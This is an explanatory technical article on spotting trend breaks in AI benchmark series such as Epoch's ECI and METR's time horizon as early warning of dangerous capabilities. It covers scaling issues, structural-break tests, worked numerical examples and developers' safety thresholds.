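# Detecting trend breaks in AI benchmark scores as a warning of dangerous capabilities

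## What a regime shift is and why it might give warning

A regime shift is a lasting change in how a series of measurements behaves, such as a new level or a new rate of growth. Economists look for regime shifts in inflation and output, and engineers look for them in measurements of manufactured parts. In AI, the measurements are the benchmark scores of successive models. A change in how fast those scores rise might give early warning of a dangerous capability, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer networks without human help.

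A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as several hundred chemistry questions or pieces of faulty software to repair, that evaluators give to every model so that they can compare the results. Developers and outside evaluators run benchmarks on each new frontier model, which is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and the scores in date order form a series. Some researchers combine many benchmarks into a general index, such as the research organisation Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The evaluation group METR instead tracks the time horizon, which is the task length, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds in half of its attempts.

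### Capability thresholds and the need for notice

A capability threshold is a level of ability, or a rate of progress, at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated such policies in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

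A developer that discovers a High capability after training can delay the release while it builds protections. If the capability is Critical, the stricter rule applies to work already in progress, so the developer must have the protections ready or stop that work.

OpenAI was in the second position in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had run the evaluations over the previous few days and reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that many workloads were still on hold, that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest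 models for two weeks, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run had not resumed. A separate security incident involving the company Hugging Face had also prompted these changes. Still, with a few months' notice, OpenAI could have done much of the engineering for the stricter controls before it needed them.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for advance warning through "alert thresholds", which should trip when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. The gap between the alert threshold and the dangerous level is a safety buffer. If the rate of progress suggests that this buffer has become too small, the company may test more often or move the threshold.

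Detecting a regime shift could help with that last provision. A buffer is measured in ability, so a developer needs to know the rate of progress to work out how much time it gives. Suppose experts expect a dangerous capability once a general index has risen another 8 points. The developer has a year if the index rises 2 points a quarter, but only six months if it rises 4, even though on the day the rate changes no model is any closer to the danger than the plan assumed. An evaluator who noticed the new rate quickly could shorten the timetable before any model produced a worrying result on a test for the dangerous capability itself.

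### Level shifts and slope changes

Regime shifts differ in what they do to a forecast. Let an index $y_t$ start from $a$ and rise by $b$ points a quarter, with random error $\varepsilon_t$, and let something change after quarter $\tau$. From then on

$$y_t = a + bt + d + c\,(t-\tau) + \varepsilon_t \qquad (t > \tau),$$

where $d$ is the size of a one-off jump and $c$ is the change in the growth rate. In a level shift, $d$ differs from zero and $c$ does not: the index jumps once and the old rate of growth resumes. In a slope change, $c$ differs from zero, so the rate of growth itself has changed for good. The slope ratio, $(b+c)/b$, expresses the new rate as a multiple of the old one. "Trend break" is another name for a regime shift in which the rate changes.

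A level shift uses up part of the buffer, but forecasts that start from the new level and use the old rate are correct again. After an upward slope change, forecasts that use the old rate fall further behind actual scores every quarter.

Early on, a level shift and a lasting change in slope can look the same. Suppose an index has these invented quarterly gains: 1, 3, 2, 2, 5, 3, 4, 4. The true change comes after the fourth quarter, when the average gain rises from 2 points to 4, a slope ratio of 2. An analyst at the end of the fifth quarter has seen only 1, 3, 2, 2, 5. The 5 might be noise, a level shift after which gains will drop back to about 2, or the first quarter of faster growth. The analyst needs data from later quarters to tell which, and a better statistical method cannot make up for not having them.

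Real series can contain both kinds of change at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight candidate curves to each of four measures of AI progress. On three of them, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, two separate straight lines described the data best, one for "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and one for the rest. The reasoning models had made a one-off jump and were improving two to three times as fast as the rest.

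### Three events that need not coincide

People who talk about an AI "acceleration" often don't distinguish between a change in the trend of a general index, a sudden rise on one particular task, and the crossing of a capability threshold. Any of these can happen without the others. The table shows three possible histories, over eight quarters, for a hypothetical developer that tracks a general index and also gives its models a hacking test. The developer's policy requires stronger safeguards once a model solves 50% of the test.

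| History | Gain on the general index, by quarter | Hacking test, % solved | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 2, 2, 5, 3, 4, 4 | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 17 | The general trend changed |
| B | 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 1, 2, 2 | 10, 11, 12, 13, 40, 41, 42, 43 | One task jumped |
| C | 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 1, 2, 2 | 36, 38, 40, 42, 44, 46, 48, 50 | The threshold was crossed |

In history A, the models have become much better at a skill such as mathematics, which raises the index. An alarm about the index would be correct, but hacking ability still rises as slowly as before and stays far from the threshold. In history B, the models have learned one step that many hacking tasks share. This causes a level shift in the hacking score but barely moves an index that averages dozens of benchmarks. Researchers call a capability emergent when it appears unexpectedly in training and is hard to predict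 even with full knowledge of the training set-up.

History C is a problem for anyone who relies on trend breaks. The model crosses the threshold in the eighth quarter without any change in the behaviour of either series, so even a perfect detector would correctly have raised no alarm. Simple extrapolation would have worked better, because a straight line through the first four hacking scores reaches 50% in exactly the eighth quarter.

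Trends can also differ between two measures of the same models doing the same work. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, had models design experiments for eight AI research problems and compared them with human experts. One measure was how much less computing a model needed than the best expert to reach the same result. On that measure, frontier models have doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The other measure was based only on the quality of the final result, and it doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Anyone claiming that "the trend has broken" therefore needs to say which measure they mean.

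Actual thresholds are also harder to observe than the 50% line in the table. For example, OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber covers a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. Benchmark scores are only evidence about whether a model can do this, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that results before release do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is one partial exception to the separation of the three events, because under it a doubled rate of AI progress can itself count as crossing the threshold for automated research if automation plausibly explains much of the speedup.

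### Looking back and watching live

Retrospective (or offline) detection uses a complete set of data to determine whether a series changed, and when. Casini and Perron (2018) survey econometric tests of this kind in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*. Warning requires online detection, in which observations arrive one at a time and the analyst has to decide after each one whether to raise an alarm. *A novel changepoint detection algorithm* (2008) points out that the terms "offline" and "online" describe the problem better than they describe the algorithm. An evaluator can rerun a retrospective test after every new model, but each rerun is another chance of a false alarm, so a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time in a single use is more likely to give one over a year of repeated use.

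In the standard terms for judging an online method, the detection delay is the time between a real change and the alarm it triggers. A false alarm is an alarm when nothing has changed, and a missed detection is a real change that triggers no alarm. The usual aim, as stated in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is to make the delay as short as possible while holding the probability of a false alarm at a chosen level.

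A crude rule applied to the example series shows why the two goals conflict. Suppose the rule raises an alarm when a quarter's gain exceeds the previous quarter's by at least $k$ points. With $k = 2$, it raises a false alarm in the second quarter, when the gain rises from 1 to 3. With $k = 3$, it raises an alarm in the fifth quarter, one quarter after the change. With $k = 4$, it never raises an alarm, and the analyst misses a doubling of the growth rate. We can tell that 3 is the right setting only because we already know when the growth rate changed.

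Better methods face the same trade-off between speed and false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) simulated a small rise in the average of a noisy series after 500 observations. The method added up evidence of a change and raised an alarm when the total passed a set level. With the level set at 2, it took 60 observations to report the change. A level of 1 would have detected the change much sooner, but would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

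For safety the quantity of interest is lead time, the time between the alarm and the moment the dangerous capability is present. It is negative if the alarm comes late. If the growth rate changes at time $\tau$, the alarm comes at $T$ and the capability arrives at $C$, then

$$\text{lead time} = C - T = (C - \tau) - (T - \tau).$$

The last bracket is the detection delay. A better method can shorten it, but no method can change $C - \tau$, the time between the break and the danger. The developer in the earlier example had 8 points to go. If the example series changes after its fourth quarter, the next gains are 5 and 3, so the capability arrives at the end of the sixth quarter. An alarm at the end of the fifth quarter leaves one quarter to prepare. An alarm at the end of the seventh has a lead time of minus one quarter, even though a delay of three observations would be excellent in most applications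 of these methods.

AI benchmark data are poorly suited to this kind of analysis. A developer releases only a few frontier models a year, at irregular dates. At four a year, the 60 observations in the simulation by Xie and colleagues would take fifteen years to collect, though detecting larger changes takes fewer. Pooling developers still yields few observations. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models from 2023 to 2026, and three of those were not at the frontier when they appeared. Because release dates are irregular, a burst of releases can also look like faster progress when only the schedule has changed, an effect that Epoch AI had to correct for. Scores are also uncertain. The best model in *TasteVal* needed 2.3 times less computing than the expert, but the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, wide enough to hide nearly two doublings.

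Existing attempts to detect accelerations in AI have used fairly simple tools. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted a line with a single bend to a general index and compared the slopes on either side. They called their method ad hoc and suggested that work on time series and sequential testing might offer something more reliable. Three families of methods from those fields are the obvious candidates. Structural-break tests check whether separate trends before and after some date fit the series better than one trend does, by more than chance would explain. Bayesian online change-point detection updates, with each new score, the probability that the current regime began one observation ago, two observations ago, and so on back to the start. Markov regime-switching models assume that the series moves between a few hidden states, such as slow and fast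 growth, and estimate the probability of each state at each date.

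## Turning benchmark scores into a series that can be tested

A raw benchmark score is the percentage of tasks that one model solved. To look for a change in trend, an analyst has to put the scores of many models on a common scale and decide which models and dates to include in the series. Either step can create a break in the series when ability grew steadily, or hide a real change in how fast ability grew.

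### Why accuracy on a single benchmark bends

Every benchmark has a floor and a ceiling. Models too weak for it all score about 0%, or about 25% by guessing if each question has four answer choices, and models that are strong enough all score about 100%. Epoch AI points out that a benchmark can therefore compare models only while their scores are between these limits, and models now improve so fast that this period is short.

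The Epoch Capabilities Index describes this with an S-shaped curve. In the version that Ho and colleagues published,

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

$m$ is a model, $b$ is a benchmark, and the score runs from 0 to 1. $C_m$ is the model's ability, and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, the ability a model needs to score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise as ability passes that point, and the logistic function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

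Suppose ability rises by 5 points every quarter, and evaluators track it with two benchmarks of difficulty 145. One has a steep slope of 0.20 and the other a shallow slope of 0.08.

| Quarter | Ability $C$ | Accuracy, steep benchmark | Accuracy, shallow benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 2% | 17% |
| 2 | 130 | 5% | 23% |
| 3 | 135 | 12% | 31% |
| 4 | 140 | 27% | 40% |
| 5 | 145 | 50% | 50% |
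| 6 | 150 | 73% | 60% |
| 7 | 155 | 88% | 69% |
| 8 | 160 | 95% | 77% |
| 9 | 165 | 98% | 83% |

Ability grew at the same rate throughout, but accuracy on the steep benchmark makes progress seem to speed up and then, by quarter 9, nearly stop. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points in the first two quarters and by 38 in the next two, a slope ratio of almost 4. On the shallow benchmark, it rose in almost a straight line. Both slopes are realistic. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML.

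The ceiling can also hide a real acceleration. If ability began to rise by 10 points per quarter after quarter 7, accuracy on the steep benchmark would go from 88% to 98% and then to just under 100%. The last three gains would be 15, 10 and less than 2 percentage points, which would look like a slowdown.

An analyst who knows $\alpha$ and $D$ can undo the bend by solving the equation for ability:

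$$C = D + \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the score. But this magnifies errors near the floor and ceiling. On the steep benchmark, an error of one percentage point changes the estimated ability by 0.2 points when accuracy is 50%, and by about 2.6 points when it is 98%. That is half of a quarter's true progress in the example.

### How the ECI joins benchmarks that few models share

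No benchmark has stayed in its useful range for long, so a long series has to combine several. Hardly any model has been tested on all of them, so the ECI links the benchmarks through models that were tested on more than one. Suppose that all slopes are 1, and that model A scores 95% on an old benchmark and 27% on a newer one. The curve places A about 3 units above the old benchmark and 1 unit below the new one, so the new one is about 4 units harder. Model B was tested only on the new benchmark and scored 73%, which places it about 1 unit above that benchmark. B is therefore about 2 units better than A, and the curve predicts that it would score over 99% on the old benchmark.

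Ho and colleagues made all such comparisons at once, for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. After dropping models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, they had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They fitted the abilities, difficulties and slopes by minimizing the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The fit did not use release dates, so it does not force the abilities to grow steadily over time.

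Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale on which ability is measured. Doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving the slopes leaves every prediction the same, as does adding a constant to all the abilities and difficulties. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The choice of scale doesn't affect the ratio of growth rates before and after a break, because rescaling multiplies both rates by the same number.

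Epoch AI fits the current index with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible abilities for each model. The method allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. The values for the two anchor models are fixed by definition, so they have no uncertainty, and every other model's range describes its position relative to them.

The fit can change old scores, which matters for detecting breaks. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a model's score may shift slightly as results for other models come in, even if its own results are the same. Ho and colleagues also suspected that their fit overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had yet scored well on them. Testing a detector on today's version of the series therefore gives it information that nobody had at the time. A fair test requires a saved copy of the series from each date.

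The measured growth rate also depends on which benchmarks are included. When Ho and colleagues refitted the index 100 times on random subsets of benchmarks, the growth rate at the frontier ranged from 0.43 to 0.64 units a year in 95% of the fits. If a change in the mix of benchmarks midway through a series moved the estimate from the bottom of this range to the top, growth would seem to speed up by about half. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* offers a partial check by rescoring models on one subject at a time, such as mathematics or software engineering, with most of the difficulties and slopes taken from the general index. A break that appears in only one subject is weaker evidence of a general change.

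Developers may also train towards particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading developers report in their announcements with ones they don't. Models did 0.12 units better on the reported benchmarks, and normal progress is about 0.55 units a year, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

### METR's time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals attempt each task, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes its length. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each model then gets six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results. With $t$ for the length of a task and $h_m$ for the time horizon of model $m$, the curve is

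$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta_m\,(\log_2 h_m - \log_2 t)\big).$$

When $t = h_m$, the bracket is zero, so the model succeeds half the time. The number $\beta_m$ sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The equation has the same form as the ECI's, with the logarithm of the horizon as ability and the logarithm of task length as difficulty.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people. Models are usually several times faster on tasks they can do. The model's even chance of success on two-hour tasks is an overall rate, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

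Analysts use the logarithm of the horizon because horizons have grown exponentially. If a horizon doubles at a steady pace from 1 hour to 2, 4, 8 and 16, the gains in hours are 1, 2, 4 and 8, and a test for faster growth would raise a false alarm because the doubling time never changed. In base-2 logarithms the values are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so every gain is 1, and a change in slope means a change in the doubling time. METR found that steady exponential growth fit the horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than linear growth in hours, and also better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

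The estimates for recent models are very uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took these values from METR's data file in October 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Width of interval, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 hours | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours | 3.5 |

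If horizons double every four months, the interval for Opus 4.6 covers about 14 months of progress. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR with little evidence of where the model's ability ends.

Some of the error may also be in one direction, and largest for the newest models. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting errors in task lengths might cut the horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from no cut to 60%. Leaving out public tasks cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, or about three-quarters of a doubling, but changed the horizons of most other models little. An error that affects only the last few points bends the end of the series, where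 someone watching for a break will look.

Equal steps on the logarithmic scale may also represent unequal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with task length. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rises almost linearly with the logarithm of task length. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If ability grows steadily, the measured horizon will grow faster when models enter the flat stretch and slower when they leave it, so a detector could report two breaks even though the trend in ability had not changed.

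Even with a correct scale, the shape of the trend would remain uncertain. A Bayesian reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four trend shapes to the same results and found that all four fit equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. A straight line predicted that a 125-year horizon would arrive between mid-2031 and late 2033, while a quadratic curve predicted between mid-2028 and early 2032.

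### Which models count, and on what dates

Most analysts keep only the frontier series, the scores of models that beat every earlier model. This removes small and cheap models that weren't meant to be the best. But a noisy score is more likely to set a record when the error raises it, and this effect grows with the number of models competing. If four equally able models come out in a quarter instead of one, and each score has an error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score will be about 1 point higher on average. More releases can therefore produce a small level shift even if the models are no better. The alternative is to follow each company's main numbered releases, which avoids selecting models by their scores but includes some disappointing ones.

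Irregular release dates can also distort the measured rate of progress. If a developer's models improve by 2 points a quarter but it releases nothing in the third quarter, the gains from one release to the next are 2, 2 and 4, and progress seems to double. Carrying the old score forward through the empty quarter gives quarterly gains of 2, 2, 0 and 4. Drawing a straight line between the releases on either side of the gap gives 2, 2, 2 and 2, which is correct. Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways, including both of these treatments of gaps and the two choices of models above, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

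Filling gaps with straight lines works well in retrospect but not for live warning, because at the end of the third quarter nobody knows the fourth quarter's score. It can also turn four releases a year into 365 daily values without adding any information, so a test that treated those values as independent observations would greatly overstate the certainty of its results.

A model can also enter the series some time after its abilities first existed. A developer may use a model internally before releasing it. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, and often publishes later than that. A 2026 version of METR's page gave no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR cautions readers against treating the page as a complete record of the most capable models.

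### Changing conditions and too few hard tasks

A model's score depends on how the evaluator runs the model. Reasoning models do better when they can generate more text before answering, and most models do better on practical tasks with good tools. METR tries each model on a small set of practice tasks before choosing a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. Many of the scores in the ECI come from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different models. According to the news site Aigazine, the index now takes each model's best result across all its settings, so a model with more settings has more chances at a high score.

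If an evaluator doubles the amount of text that models may generate and keeps the new limit, the series will show a level shift, whereas raising the limit every quarter will make the series grow faster. The evaluator can separate the effect of the limit from improvements in the models by running the previous model under the new limit as well and subtracting the change in its score. A higher limit does make a model more capable in practice, so there is a case for leaving the increase in the series, as long as everyone knows its cause.

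Changes to the measurement itself can also create a false trend break. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its curve-fitting that had affected its published horizons. It had also moved to a larger set of tasks, and it keeps the old and new series separate on its page. Anyone who joined the two series without rescoring the earlier models could mistake the switch between them for a change in AI progress.

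The shortage of hard tasks is more difficult to fix. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks as far longer and more open-ended. In one, models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of the designs useful.

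The ECI has a related gap. Epoch AI scores a model only if at least four of its benchmark results lie between 10% and 90%. A new model that scores above 90% on nearly every benchmark therefore gets no ECI score until evaluators test it on harder ones. So the series can lack its newest point when a model has made an unusually large jump.

### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

Before indices like these existed, researchers argued about whether sudden jumps were real. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent because extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted them.

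Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps often came from the way researchers scored the answers. If a model has a 60% chance of getting each step of a ten-step task right, its chance of getting all ten right is 0.6%. As its chance on each step rises steadily to 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%, its chance of getting all ten right rises to 3%, 11%, 35% and 100%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic answers that were nearly right, the jumps in their GPT-3 results became smooth curves. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the apparent cases of emergence appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

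Wei answered that people want an exact answer for many tasks, and that partial credit for a wrong sum is of little use. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted results against how well models predicted text in training. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction reached a certain level, even with smooth scoring. Changing the metric therefore removes many jumps but not all. Schaeffer and other colleagues later showed that how predictable a benchmark score is also depends on the metric.

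Both kinds of scoring are useful for a warning system. A cyberattack that needs ten steps fails if any step fails, so an all-or-nothing score measures the danger more directly. The success rate on single steps starts to rise earlier, and its trend is easier to extrapolate. In the example above, a model that gets 80% of steps right passes the whole test only one time in nine, but two equal improvements would make it pass every time.

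### Whether capability has a scale at all

Gregory Lewis makes a more basic objection in *General capability* (2026). A claim that progress has sped up requires a scale on which every unit stands for the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature, and he argues that no measure of AI has one. Better models get higher scores, so the order is informative, but the distances between scores depend on assumptions. In the ECI, they depend on every benchmark following the same S-shaped curve once the analyst has shifted and stretched it. If chess puzzles and coding tasks follow differently shaped curves, a straight trend in the index could correspond to a bent trend in ability, or the reverse.

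The ECI and the time horizon both point to an acceleration in 2024, but they may not be independent evidence of one, because the same shift towards reasoning tasks could have bent both series. In that period evaluators introduced many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning, the skills at which the new reasoning models were best. Lewis estimates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's tasks come from several collections, ranging from very short tasks to longer ones, and the time horizon trend bends at about the point where models finish the short ones.

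Epoch AI considers the ECI linear by design. It writes in its FAQ that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and that relative changes in slope show faster or slower progress. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. This explains how to read the index, but the index still depends on the assumption about curves.

When Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the line predicted scores about as well, so the index doesn't depend much on the choice between them. But both versions still assume that one shape fits every benchmark, which is the point in dispute. Ho and colleagues also found that their index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. That shows the two measures have a lot in common, but an error shared by both would also raise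 the figure. Nguyen and Fithian's work is more useful here because it estimates the distortion directly. Their curve is close to straight above 30 minutes, which makes comparisons among recent models safer than comparisons across the flat stretch below that.

An analyst could also score each model only on benchmarks older than the model itself, so that nobody could have designed them around its strengths. Lewis expects that this would shrink the 2024 acceleration only slightly, but doesn't think that would settle the question. Another test is to compare trends across developers. If the scale is bent, the trends should all bend at about the same score, even if the developers reach it at different dates.

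The objection does not affect warnings based on a fixed score, because whether a model has passed that score depends only on the order of scores, which a distorted scale preserves. It does affect claims that progress has doubled, since these assume that equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability. Some safety policies now use a rule of this kind.

### The example series

The invented gains from the previous section, 1, 3, 2, 2, 5, 3, 4 and 4, avoid all these problems because they come from an index with a reliable scale and one frontier model every quarter. If the index starts at 100, its next values are 101, 104, 106, 108, 113, 116, 120 and 124. The true average gain is 2 points at first and then 4, and the noise in each gain has a standard deviation of 1 point.

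A break is easier to test for in gains than in levels. A slope change, which appears as a bend in the levels, becomes a step in the gains from one constant average to another, here from 2 to 4. Most methods for detecting change handle such a step most simply. A level shift of size $d$ instead adds $d$ to a single gain and leaves the later ones unchanged.

Taking gains has a cost when the scores contain measurement error. If the second quarter's score is 1 point too high, the second gain is 1 point too large and the third is 1 point too small. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the error in the score for quarter $t$, independent from quarter to quarter with variance $s^2$. Each gain then contains the error $\varepsilon_t - \varepsilon_{t-1}$, which has variance $2s^2$. Neighbouring gains share one error with opposite signs, so their covariance is $-s^2$ and their correlation is

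$$\frac{-s^2}{2s^2} = -\frac{1}{2}.$$

Noise can also come from progress itself, because some quarters bring more real improvement than others. This noise does not reverse in the next quarter. When both kinds of noise are present, the correlation lies between $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ and 0.

The simplest versions of the detection methods treat the noise in each gain as independent, which is right only if all the noise comes from uneven progress and none from measurement error. In the example, the deviations from the true averages are −1, 1, 0, 0, 1, −1, 0 and 0. The correlation between neighbours is −0.5, the value measurement error alone would produce, but with eight observations that could easily be chance. If the fifth quarter's gain of 5 includes a lucky score, the drop to 3 in the sixth is partly the same error reversing, so it is weaker evidence against a lasting change than it would be if the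 two gains were independent.

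## Structural-break tests and the acceleration of 2024

Separate trends before and after some date always fit a series at least as well as a single trend, because they can follow more of the noise. A structural-break test therefore checks whether the improvement in fit is larger than noise alone would usually produce.

### A break at a known date

The economist Gregory Chow published the basic test in 1960. It works when the analyst has chosen the date of the possible break for reasons outside the series. For British inflation, the Bank of England paper *Multivariate methods for monitoring structural change* gives the examples of 1992, when inflation targeting began, and 1997, when the central bank became independent. For AI, an analyst might choose September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini.

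The squared error of a fit is the sum of the squared gaps between the observations and the fitted values. Let $S_0$ be the squared error of a single fit to all the data, and $S_1$ the combined squared error of separate fits before and after the chosen date. Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, gives the test statistic as

$$F = \frac{(S_0 - S_1)/k}{S_1/(n-2k)},$$

where $n$ is the number of observations and $k$ is the number of fitted quantities that may change at the break. The top of the fraction is the improvement from allowing a break, per extra quantity. The bottom is an estimate of the noise that remains. If nothing has changed, $F$ is usually close to 1 or below it.

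In the example series, the gains are 1, 3, 2, 2, 5, 3, 4 and 4. Their average is 3, and the squared error around it is 12. Splitting them after the fourth quarter gives averages of 2 and 4, with a squared error of 2 in each half and 4 in total. Only the average gain changes, so $k = 1$ and

$$F = \frac{(12-4)/1}{4/(8-2)} = 12.$$

With eight observations and independent, normally distributed noise, $F$ exceeds 5.99 by chance 5% of the time and reaches 12 or more about 1.3% of the time. An analyst who had named the fourth quarter in advance would therefore have good evidence of a break.

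### Searching for the date

Analysts usually don't know the break date in advance. An analyst who notices that the gains rise after the fourth quarter and then runs a Chow test there has already searched the series by eye, so the critical value of 5.99 no longer applies. The sup-F test ("sup" is short for supremum) makes the search part of the procedure by calculating $F$ for every date in a permitted range and keeping the largest value.

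| Break after quarter | Squared error of the two fits | $F$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 9.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 9.3 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 10.9 | 0.6 |

The largest $F$ is again 12, and the date where it occurs is the estimated break date. But testing several dates makes it more likely that noise alone will produce a large value. In one series of 200 observations that Zivot simulated without any break, $F$ was 0.8 at the midpoint, while the largest $F$ over all permitted dates was 2.9. The usual theory also fails because, if there was no break, there is no break date to estimate.

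Donald Andrews worked out critical values for long series in 1993, and Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gave more accurate ones. When one quantity may change and the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the series, the 5% critical value is 8.68, compared with 3.84 for a known break date in a long series. A narrower search needs a smaller correction, so leaving out 25% at each end lowers the value to 7.87.

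The example passes at both levels. But at the 1% level the two critical values are 12.16 and 11.28, so a result of 12 would pass only under the rule with the lower value. With only eight quarters, both rules permit the same dates, after quarters 2 to 6. Andrews' table lists different critical values for them because it is meant for series long enough that the two rules permit different dates.

### Why eight points are too few for the standard table

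The bigger problem is that short series produce large values of $F$ by chance more often than the table of critical values implies. Hansen (2012) showed this in *Structural Breaks* with quarterly US GDP from 1960 to 2011 and a model in which seven coefficients could change. Large-sample theory gave a p-value of 0.008, meaning that a series with no break would produce a result this strong less than 1% of the time. When Hansen instead calculated the p-value by simulating data with no break, it rose to 0.106. The GDP series had about 200 observations, far more than any series of frontier AI models.

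We can make a similar correction to the example without large-sample theory. Suppose the growth rate never changed and the eight gains were equally likely to arrive in any order. In 504 of their 5,040 distinct orders, or 10%, the largest $F$ is 12 or more. Half of those 504 orders show a slowdown, so the chance is 5% for an analyst looking only for faster growth. The evidence is therefore borderline, though it seemed to have only about a 1% chance of arising from noise.

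The example's $F$ also falls short of the 5% critical value that the statistician K. J. Worsley calculated for small samples. Gama's *Worsley.Likelihood.Ratio.Test.Critical.Values* reproduces Worsley's table, which gives 3.66 for ten observations. Worsley's statistic is the square root of $F$, so this corresponds to an $F$ of about 13.4.

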